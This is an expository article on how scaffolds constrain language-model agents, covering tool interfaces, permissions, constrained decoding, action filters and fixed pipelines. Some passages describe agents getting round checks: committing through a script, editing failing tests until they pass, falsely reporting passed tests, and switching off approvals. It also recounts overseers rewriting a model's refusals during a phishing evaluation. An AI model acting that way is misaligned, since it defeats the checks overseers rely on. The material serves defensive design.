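# Scaffolding around language-model agents: how external structure constrains what they do

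## What a scaffold is and the three ways to constrain an agent

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly on an environment, such as a code repository or a web browser. Engineers call that software a scaffold. The scaffold assembles the text the model receives, lists the actions available to it, carries out or refuses each action the model proposes, and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that each consist of a scaffold built around the company's own models.

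Developers can try to make an agent follow a rule in three ways. They can state the rule in the text the model reads. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Or they can write code in the scaffold that checks each proposed action before it is carried out. The choice matters most when the model produces an output that breaks the rule, because only scaffold code can then stop that output from taking effect.

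### From a language model to an agent

Suppose a programmer wants to fix a bug in a date parser. If someone pastes in the bug report and the source file, a bare model can write out a corrected file, but the file on disk doesn't change. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a bare model as answering one prompt and then stopping, with no loop and no memory between calls.

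A loop is a program that calls the model, does something with the output, and calls the model again with the result. A loop alone achieves little for the date parser because it can only feed the model's own text back to it. The agent also needs tools, which are functions in the scaffold that, for instance, read a file or run a shell command. The scaffold describes the available tools in the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, structured text containing the function's name and arguments. For example, `run_command("pytest")` would run a Python project's tests. This text has no effect until the scaffold parses it and runs the function. In the coding agent that *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds from scratch, a proposed file change remains part of the model's response until the scaffold accepts and dispatches it.

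The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold also keeps a record of the run and sends it with each call. Contexts have a maximum length, which means that in long runs the scaffold must select what to send. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes a crude way to do this. The report's simplest agent dropped its earliest actions once the record outgrew the context, and saved long command outputs to a file that the model could open later.

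An agent with a loop, tools and memory can fix a bug, but it can also delete the repository. Permissions determine which tool calls run immediately, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. At METR, a human overseer did part of this work by reviewing many actions with side effects before the program executed them. In a test of phishing ability, the overseer also redirected the agent's emails to an address the overseer controlled.

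These four additions roughly match a formal definition. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) removes a loop, a tool interface, context management and control in turn to argue that each is necessary for a harness and that together they are sufficient. Without control, for example, the system still acts, but nobody can tell whether its final message accurately describes what it did. De Macedo counts a mechanism as control only if it works whether or not the model cooperates, a criterion that is also useful well beyond the definition. A cap on the number of tool calls meets it, but printing a line to a log does not.

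De Macedo's condition on context management looks too strict, because it excludes an agent that plainly works. It requires the selection of context to depend on the content of the task, so cutting old text by length alone does not qualify. METR's simplest agent would fail this condition, and so would mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that never trims its history. Yet *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger.

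### One turn of the loop

The loop in its usual form goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over actions conditional on the context. The context is the whole history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Earlier systems already worked this way. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it can influence later steps.

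For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, three actions on Wikipedia. It could search for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. On Fever, a test of fact checking, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in text without acting. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, ReAct scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. A hand count of the HotpotQA failures helps explain the mixed result. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. Yao and colleagues attribute both differences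 to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which kept the model closer to its sources but left it less free in how it reasoned.

The ReAct paper also tested a rule enforced outside the model. If ReAct had produced no answer to a HotpotQA question after seven steps, the system switched to a majority vote over 21 chain-of-thought answers. This raised the score from 27.4% to 35.1%, although the vote alone scored 33.4%.

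A modern coding agent runs through much the same turn. The scaffold sends the model the task, the tool descriptions and the record so far. The model writes some reasoning, perhaps that the parser mishandles two-digit years, and then writes a tool call to edit a line. The scaffold checks this text for a valid call. If it finds none, it can return an error message as the observation. If it finds one, it checks the permissions, runs the function (in METR's case inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one) and adds the call and its result to the record. Then it calls the model again. The run ends when the model declares the task finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

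### Where the word came from, and what it covers

The origin of "scaffolding" in this sense is unclear. The AI safety site AISafety.info cites *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) as an early use, but that paper uses the word for the help a visual editor gives its users. The chains those users built are closer to the later meaning. In a chain, the output of one model call becomes the input of the next, with ordinary JavaScript in between. One of the four participants wanted every generated story to close with "The End". When the participant asked for the phrase in the story outline, a later step wrote a paragraph that repeated it. The participant then deleted the request and added a line of code that appended the phrase.

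The word "scaffold" was in print in its current sense by April 2023. The blog post *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) described systems that "wrap a programmatic scaffold around an LLM core", and compared the model to a computer's processor, the context to its working memory and the scaffold to the program. It used "scaffolded" rather than "agentized" because many such programs, such as a book summariser, are not agents. That October, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used "scaffolding program" for code that structures several calls to a model whose weights stay fixed. METR adopted the same phrase in December.

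"Harness" became the dominant term in 2026. De Macedo traces the word from armour and horse tack to software engineering's test harness, the code that runs other code under controlled conditions, and then to the evaluation harness, which runs a model through a benchmark. The evaluation sense is still in use, which causes confusion. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act.

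Definitions differ on whether a scaffold includes text or only code. AISafety.info restricts the term to code built around the model and excludes anything that alters the model's internals. Hugging Face includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the broadest definition of the three, covering all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model, including settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

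The other disagreement is whether scaffold and harness differ. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the developer's code assembles before the first user message (system prompt, tool descriptions, a register of helper agents) and "harness" for what runs afterwards. Hugging Face draws a similar line between what the model works from and what executes its calls. Both accounts put the loop in the harness. Barbaste and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms, but where they separate them, they put the loop in the scaffold and reserve "harness" for the finished product. A Hugging Face employee heard many differing explanations of the terms at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

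*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that agents rebuild or extend the material supposedly prepared beforehand while they run, which is a good reason to drop the distinction. Bui's own agent, OpenDev, compiles its system prompt and tool descriptions in advance, but compiles them again whenever new tools appear. The broad sense also suits the question of what constrains an agent. A scaffold is therefore everything in the agent except the model's weights and the environment it acts on, and most papers of 2026 use "harness" in the same sense.

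### Eight components

Papers differ on the number of parts. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, list six, Barbaste and colleagues list seven, and Gertler and colleagues propose eight. Gertler and colleagues require each component to recur across systems, correspond to a mechanism that can fail separately, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. They illustrate their list with an agent that does research in a web browser.

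| Component | In the browser agent | Enables or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Draws up a search plan, compares sources in stages, stops once it has answered the questions | Mostly enables; the stopping rule restricts |
| Context and memory | Supplies the question, retrieved pages and notes; keeps the source list through the session | Enables |
| Tool and action interfaces | Offers web search, page opening, PDF text extraction and note-taking | Both: the agent can do these things and has no tool for others |
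| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence | Guides, without enforcement |
| Sandboxing | Opens certain domains and one project folder; blocks downloaded files from running | Restricts |
| Permission model | Lets searching and reading proceed; holds sign-ins, uploads and form submissions for the user's approval | Restricts |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks that cited pages support the claims; logs searches and tool calls | Checks and records |
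| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Saves progress after each stage, retries failed requests, stops at time or loop limits | Retries enable; limits restrict |

Gertler and colleagues sort the components into three bands. The top four rows form a cognitive band, which determines what the agent can do. Sandboxing and permissions form a control band, which determines what it is allowed to do, and the remaining two components form an assurance band. The components don't fit these bands perfectly. A short list of tools is among the most effective restrictions a developer can impose, yet it falls in the cognitive band, and Gertler and colleagues call tool use both a capability and a control.

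Gertler and colleagues argue persuasively for keeping sandboxing separate from permissions. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, network addresses and processes that the agent's code can reach. Permissions govern what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. A process can stay within its sandbox and still destroy the user's work there, which is a failure of permissions. A careful approval policy doesn't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. If a vendor reports only a "security layer", its customers can't tell which of these failures they face. The evidence for all eight components comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat the components' use beyond coding agents as a hypothesis.

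### Context, weights and code

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's recent history as a movement outward through three layers: weights, context and harness. The paper is about where an agent's abilities come from, but a developer can also constrain an agent at each of these layers. A little notation shows how the layers differ.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Since the output normally involves chance, write p(y | c; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y from the context c. The scaffold then applies a map f from outputs to executed actions, where "do nothing" is one possible value. The map can also take account of the state of the run, such as which commands have already succeeded. The probability that the agent actually carries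 out an action a is the sum over all outputs that lead to it:

P(a) = Σ p(y | c; θ), over every y for which f(y) = a

A prompt instruction, a rule stated in words, changes c. Fine-tuning changes θ. Scaffold code changes f.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The last step of its computation, the softmax function, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a complete output is a product of these token probabilities, so it is also above zero. A new instruction or new weights can greatly shrink the terms of the sum for P(a), but they cannot remove any. Code can remove terms, and if f maps no output to the action a, the sum has no terms and P(a) is zero for all weights and every context, including one that an attacker wrote.

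A soft constraint, such as an instruction, makes an action less likely, while a hard constraint is code that blocks any action it recognises as forbidden, whatever the model outputs. Even a small chance of a violation matters because agents take many steps. If an instruction leaves a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

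A model's output depends on its context even at temperature zero, a setting developers often use, as METR did, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Nearly all outputs then have a probability of zero in any one context, but which output remains still depends on the context, and an agent's context fills up with files, web pages and error messages that nobody saw in advance. In METR's runs, a change of context could override a trained tendency. The models had learned to refuse unethical requests, and in one phishing run they refused ten times. Overseers replaced sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that the model would make a plan, and let it continue from there. This usually ended the refusal without any change to the weights.

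The guarantee from code covers only the actions that the code recognises. A filter that rejects the command `git commit` sets the probability of that command to zero, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing and running a script that makes the commit. An agent can usually cause the effect the developer wanted to prevent in more ways than the code can identify.

System prompts are part of the scaffold under most definitions, but they work by changing the context. Bui describes five independent safety layers in OpenDev that intercept dangerous actions: rules in the prompt, limits on which tools each mode or helper agent receives, an approval system, validation inside the tools with a blocklist of dangerous patterns, and hooks, which are user-written scripts that run before a tool call and can block it. The prompt rules don't intercept anything, however. They make the model less likely to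 propose a dangerous action, but if it proposes one anyway, only the other layers can stop it. Gertler and colleagues make this distinction more clearly. They describe written guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule", and say that mandatory checks need hooks or other controls outside the model's discretion. Whether a constraint is hard depends on which term of the equation it changes, not on which file the developer keeps it in.

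Code does not always produce a hard constraint either. Leaving a tool out of the descriptions only changes the context. The model could still write the call, and it would run unless the code that executes calls refuses it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex combines fixed policy rules and an operating-system sandbox with a language model that acts as a reviewer. The scaffold enforces the reviewer's verdict strictly, but the verdict is as uncertain as any other model output. Developers seem to be moving behavioural policy from prompt text into configuration, a shift Barbaste and colleagues found when they compared successive versions of eight coding agents over one quarter of 2026.

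### Tests before commits

Consider a coding agent that must run a project's tests before it commits code (records a change in the project's version history). The full rule is that the whole test suite must have passed since the last edit to any file.

As an instruction, the rule is two sentences in the system prompt: "Run the full test suite before every commit. Commit only if all tests pass."

The developer can also train the model to follow the rule. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and each run earns a reward of 1 if a passing test run precedes every commit, with no edit in between, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make outputs of the rewarded kind more probable. Alternatively, the developer collects transcripts in which the agent always follows the rule and trains the model to imitate them.

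A code check enforces the rule with a variable in the scaffold. The variable starts as false, becomes true when the test command finishes without errors, and becomes false again at every edit. If the agent tries to commit while it is false, the scaffold blocks the commit and returns a message that the tests have not passed since the last change. That message enters the context, so the check also works as a timely instruction. A stricter version runs the tests itself at each commit, regardless of what the agent has run. As the smallest example of real control, De Macedo uses a similar loop that declares success only if the scaffold's own test run passes.

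If the agent has only the instruction, it may skip the tests, or write that they passed when it never ran them. Training can make this rarer. The code check stops the ordinary tool from committing in either case, but the agent can still get around it. If it has a general shell, it can commit from within a script. It can also edit the failing tests until they pass, which makes the variable true and satisfies the rule as written. Gertler and colleagues describe a sequence in which an agent first loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval that governed the tool. A developer can prevent some of these workarounds with more code, for instance by making the test files read-only. Code can't easily check whether the tests are any good, because a test command only shows whether they passed. To address that, the developer has to rely on instructions, training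 or a human reviewer.

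## How scaffolds limit what an agent sees and which actions it can take

The check on commits runs only after the model has proposed an action. A scaffold can also constrain an agent earlier, through the tools it offers and how it displays their results, or by blocking certain tokens as the model generates text.

### The agent-computer interface

The Linux shell suits experienced programmers, but early coding agents used it badly. The shell has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) treated language models as a new kind of software user with its own needs. They designed an "agent-computer interface", which consists of the commands available to the model and the format in which the scaffold reports the results.

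SWE-agent is an agent that fixes bugs in real repositories. Its search commands return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. A file viewer displays 100 lines at a time, and an edit command replaces a range of those lines and then displays the new version. A linter, a program that detects errors in source code, checks each edit first. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as an extra parenthesis, the scaffold discards it and shows the model what went wrong. The scaffold also cuts all but the last five observations to one line each to keep the context short.

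SWE-agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench benchmark. Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
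| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history kept in the context | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The edit command mattered most. The agent did worse with a search tool modelled on ordinary text editors, which step through matches one by one, than with no search tool. It tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or its context. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since three percentage points on this benchmark are only nine tasks.

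The overall gain is also smaller than the paper's main figure. Yang and colleagues report an improvement of 10.7 percentage points over an agent with only a shell, but SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt and that agent did not. With the example, the shell agent solved 11.0% of the tasks, which reduces the gain to 7.0 points.

The linter comes closest to a hard constraint, since the edit command cannot save a file with an error the linter classifies as serious. This is useful because failed edits tend to lead to more failed edits. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. However, the agent could still bypass the linter by using the ordinary shell to write a broken file.

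### What minimal scaffolds showed

SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, the usual Linux shell. They write on the project's page that much of their earlier work on tools and interfaces is unnecessary now that models are more capable. SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to run every model in a separate ranking, so that differences between scaffolds don't affect the comparison.

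In benchmark results collected by Guo and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in SWE-agent with its tools. The later Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.9% and 72.4%, respectively. A specialised interface therefore still seemed to add seven to ten percentage points in 2025, although these numbers come from separate reports rather than one controlled experiment.

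*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), a controlled comparison, found that scaffolds had a much smaller effect on scores. It ran three models on 642 coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only bash, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Even Inkling's results don't clearly favour the added tools, because it scored 89.9% with bash alone, compared with 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores could not differ much between scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

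Developers may no longer need a special interface to get good results from capable models, but they may still want one to restrict the agent. A bash tool lets an agent do anything the shell can do, so a scaffold that offers one can no longer control the agent by limiting its list of tools. Benchmark scores don't reflect this loss of control. Barbaste and colleagues point out that SWE-bench doesn't measure whether a scaffold prevents destructive actions on a user's code, which developers of production scaffolds put a lot of work into.

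Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of thirteen coding agents and found that each gave the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. Two of the agents use their tool lists to restrict the model. In Prometheus, the stage that edits code has five file tools, while the stage that verifies a fix can only run commands. AutoCodeRover's search stage has eight tools, all read-only, so the model cannot change the repository while it is looking for the bug.

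A scaffold can also control what the model learns about its own actions. In one configuration of Agentless, the model calls an edit tool that always returns a success message, whatever the model wrote. The scaffold collects the edits and applies them later. The model can use a familiar editing format, but it never sees the file after an edit.

Taking a decision away from the model can improve its results. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A general-purpose agent originally decided when to reset the game, and Rodionov replaced that decision with a short script that reset the game whenever it was over. The change closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and one built for this benchmark. The script added no knowledge, since the model already had the information it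 needed to follow the same convention, but Rodionov notes that the gain may partly reflect a different use of computation. The restriction was also not fully enforced, since only a prompt instruction told the model not to reset the game itself.

### Constrained decoding

Tools limit what an agent can do with its output. Constrained decoding limits the output itself. Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t at one step. Before the software picks a token, a grammar determines the set A of tokens that may come next. A grammar here is a formal description of the permitted texts, for example all valid tool calls. The software masks the other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum Z so that they again add up to one:

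p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise, where Z = Σ p(s) over all s in A

Masking prevents the model from generating disallowed tokens, whatever the prompt contains. The developer needs access to the token probabilities, either by running the model or through an option in the provider's service. Many providers offer this option, and tool calling commonly relies on it. Agent-C, a system that enforces rules while an agent runs, also uses constrained generation.

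Suppose a coding agent is about to name its next tool, and each name is one token. The model gives `ask_user` a probability of 0.60, `read_file` 0.25 and `run_tests` 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other text. The grammar allows only `read_file` and `run_tests`. Their total probability, Z, is 0.35, so their new probabilities are 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71 and 0.10/0.35 ≈ 0.29. Reading the file is 2.5 times as likely as running the tests both before and after masking.

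The agent's chance of asking the user has fallen from 60% to zero, even if asking was the right thing to do. It will read a file or run the tests instead. The resulting tool call doesn't show that the model had assigned a higher probability to another action, but the low value of Z does, so a developer could record Z and treat low values as a warning. The grammar could also include an option such as "none of these tools".

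Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this result. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let Y be the correct answer, a sequence of tokens. If the grammar permits Y, its probability under masking is

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where the Z values are those at each step along Y. None of them exceeds 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less likely. If the grammar excludes Y, its probability is zero. Grammars that contain some knowledge about the answer therefore help most. One test asked models to join the last letters of several names, and the grammar required exactly as many letters as there were names. Constraints of this kind improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

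Other experiments seem to contradict the proof. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON, a standard data format, with a single field for the answer. Under constrained decoding, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Without the constraint, the model would have begun with ordinary prose, so the opening brace and the other required symbols had very low probabilities. The grammar forced the model to output them anyway, and it had to give the answer before working it out.

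Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

The two papers are compatible. The proof assumes that the reasoning already exists and the grammar applies only to the answer, whereas in the algebra example the grammar prevented the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues say that the effect of constraining the reasoning is indeterminate in general. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", results usually improved, but one model lost 6.6% on a competition mathematics test. In practice, this favors letting an agent's model reason in free text and applying the grammar only to the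 tool call.

Even a grammar that permits every good answer can distort the choice among them. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model assigns all 32 the same probability. Sampling that took the whole grammar into account would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. But masking works one token at a time, and both digits are valid as a first token, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After that the grammar allows only zeros, so 00000 comes up with probability 1/2. Each of the other sixteen valid strings keeps its original probability of 1/32. No valid string has become less likely, as the proof requires, but 00000 has received all the probability taken from the invalid strings.

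*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to avoid this bias, the software would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that the model will go on to complete a valid text. Computing that chance exactly is usually infeasible, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. This brought the results four to five times closer to the correct distribution, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking alone. Rejection sampling is simpler. The model writes complete strings without a mask, and the software discards the invalid ones. Each valid string then has its proper probability of 1/17. This takes about 1.9 attempts per valid string in this example, and far more when valid outputs are rare.

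Neither method ensures that a valid output is a good one. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes masking's guarantee as one about "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". Masking does not ensure that a generated program is correct, or even that the model finishes writing it.

### Action filters and AutoHarness

An action filter applies rejection sampling to whole actions. The model proposes a complete action, then code checks it and rejects it if it isn't allowed. Unlike masking, filtering doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

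Board games are a convenient test because their rules are exact. In a chess competition on Kaggle, a data science contest platform, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Small risks add up over a game, as they do over a long agent run. If a model has a 1% chance of making an illegal move on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of completing 40 moves without one is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

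Writing a filter by hand for every game is slow. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes having Gemini-2.5-Flash write the filters itself. This is an early case of a model writing part of its own scaffold. For each game, the model writes two Python functions. `propose_action(board)` takes the position as text and returns a legal move. `is_legal_action(board, action)` takes a position and a move, and returns true or false.

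The first version of this code is often wrong, so a search program improves it step by step:

1. The program plays the game with the current code in ten parallel copies, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops a run if the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. It collects up to five failed steps with their error messages and gives them to the model together with the code.
3. The model revises the code. If `is_legal_action` had approved the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it had correctly rejected the move, only `propose_action` needs revision.
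4. The program adds the new version to a tree of all versions so far, scores it by its share of legal moves, and selects a version to revise next.

Lou and colleagues select versions using Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability that matches its chance of being the best, given the results so far. The search therefore mostly selects promising versions but sometimes returns to others. It ends when all moves are legal or time runs out.

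Lou and colleagues ran the search on 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games that includes chess, Sudoku and many variants. They removed any lists of valid moves from the game text so that the code could not copy them. In new test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random starting points per game, the finished code made no illegal moves in any of the games. The search took an average of 14.5 steps over the 32 games they selected for full matches, and 64 steps for chess.

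The scaffold can use this code in three ways:

- As a filter, `propose_action` generates a set of legal moves and the model ranks them.
- As a verifier, the model proposes a move and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the move is illegal, the scaffold asks again and adds a warning to the prompt.
- As a policy, the code chooses every move itself, without calling the model during play.

Most of the experiments use the verifier.

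### Why legal moves are not necessarily good moves

If each attempt in the verifier's retry loop is independent and has probability q of producing a legal move, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ. With a 1% chance of an illegal move and two attempts per turn, both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, and the chance of a 40-move game without a failed turn rises from 67% with one attempt to 99.6%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads the board may propose the same illegal move again, while the warning in the prompt may help it find a different one. The scaffold also needs a rule for when every attempt fails, such as playing a move from `propose_action`.

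The same assumption shows which moves get through. Let p(a) be the probability that the model proposes the legal move a. For a to be the move accepted on attempt i, the first i − 1 attempts must all be illegal, which has probability (1 − q)ⁱ⁻¹, and the next must be a. Adding this up over all attempts gives

P(a) = p(a) · [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p(a) / q

This is the masking formula with whole moves in place of tokens and q in place of Z. For two legal moves a and b, P(a)/P(b) equals p(a)/p(b), so the filter doesn't change their relative odds. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change them either, because it reduces both probabilities by the same factor.

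Suppose a chess model proposes an illegal move 30% of the time, a winning move 14% of the time and a legal blunder 56% of the time. If the scaffold filters out illegal moves, the model plays the winning move 20% of the time and the blunder 80% of the time. It wins more often because it no longer forfeits games, but it is still four times as likely to blunder as to play the winning move.

The results of AutoHarness fit this analysis. In 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.673 for Gemini-2.5-Flash alone. The improvement was large where illegal moves had been the main problem. In Peg Jump, a puzzle about clearing pegs from a board, the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98% and the reward from 0.325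 to 0.782. In Bandit, where the player must work out which of several options gives the highest reward, more than 99% of moves were already legal, and the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208. That drop may be due to chance, since each agent played only 20 matches per game.

Even with the verifier in place, Gemini-2.5-Flash made some illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games, up to 3.4% of its moves in the Fifteen Puzzle, so the claim that the code prevents all illegal moves is too strong. This is probably because the search tests `is_legal_action` only on moves that `propose_action` generates. A language model proposes other moves, including kinds of mistakes the search never tested.

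The checker can also wrongly reject legal moves. The search scores the code by how many of its moves are legal, so a checker that rejects some legal moves can still get a perfect score. The model can then never play those moves, however strongly it prefers them, just as it can never give a good answer that a grammar excludes.

To improve the quality of play, Lou and colleagues changed the policy variant's score to 0 for an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. The search then took 89.4 steps on average. The resulting programs achieved an average reward of 0.870 in the one-player games, slightly above the 0.844 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. They did better than GPT-5.2 in three games, worse in five, and tied in eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.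 Lou and colleagues did not try this on two-player games, where a program would also have to reason about its opponent.

Without a filter, GPT-5.2 at the high setting made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 games, so stronger models have less to gain from a filter. But they can still fail badly in particular games. In Peg Jump, 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal.

Such a filter is harder to build for most other agents. A game reports every illegal move, and the search depends on that feedback. An email server accepts a message to the wrong person without returning an error, so a developer has to define which messages are forbidden before any code can check them. The checker in AutoHarness also receives only the current board and the proposed move, so it can't enforce rules that depend on earlier events. For example, a chess player may not castle if the king has already moved, which a diagram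 of the pieces doesn't show, and a coding agent may not commit if it hasn't run the tests since its last edit.

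## How scaffolds fix the order of steps

To enforce a rule that depends on earlier events, such as testing before committing, a scaffold must track what the agent has already done. It can then also determine the next step. If the agent tries to commit untested code, an action filter can only block the commit, whereas a scaffold that controls the order of steps can run the tests itself.

Scaffolds differ in how much they let the model choose the order of steps. In a fixed pipeline, code calls the model at set points, always in the same order. In a state machine, the developer defines a set of stages and the permitted moves between them, and the route depends on what happens during the run. In a free loop such as ReAct's, the model chooses every step, and any regular order comes from its instructions or from habits it acquired in training. Pipelines and free loops are both special cases of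 state machines. In a pipeline, each stage has exactly one successor, and a free loop has a single working stage that keeps returning to itself.

### Who chooses the next step

The model chooses the next step in nine of the thirteen coding agents whose source code Rombaut examined. Aider leaves the choice to the user, who selects the files and starts each round of edits. The scaffold determines the sequence in Agentless and AutoCodeRover. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within a stage, but code controls the move from one stage to the next.

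Rombaut also found five basic types of loop:

| Loop type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model picks an action, sees the result and picks another | mini-swe-agent |
| Generate, test, repair | The scaffold tests an edit and returns any errors to the model | Aider |
| Plan, then execute | One call produces a plan and later calls carry it out | Aider's "architect" mode |
| Repeated attempts | The agent makes several complete attempts and the scaffold keeps one | SWE-agent with a reviewer model |
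| Tree search | The scaffold explores alternative actions from the same point | Moatless Tools |

Eleven of the thirteen agents combine several types. AutoCodeRover, for instance, runs a multi-turn conversation inside each stage of a fixed sequence. Developers can configure Moatless Tools to run the same single-step agent in either a plain loop or a tree search. Comparing "pipelines" with "agents" can therefore mix up several design choices. Rombaut didn't measure performance, so the study doesn't show which combinations work best.

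### Agentless and the case for a fixed pipeline

Agentless is the best-known fixed pipeline for repairing software. The model first picks suspicious files, then classes and functions, then individual lines, and each call receives only what the previous stage selected. The model then writes candidate patches independently of one another, 20 by default, and the scaffold chooses among them by majority vote. The stages are separate scripts that pass results through files, so an interrupted run is easy to resume. But the pipeline never returns to an earlier stage, so if the first stage misses the faulty file, later stages never receive it.

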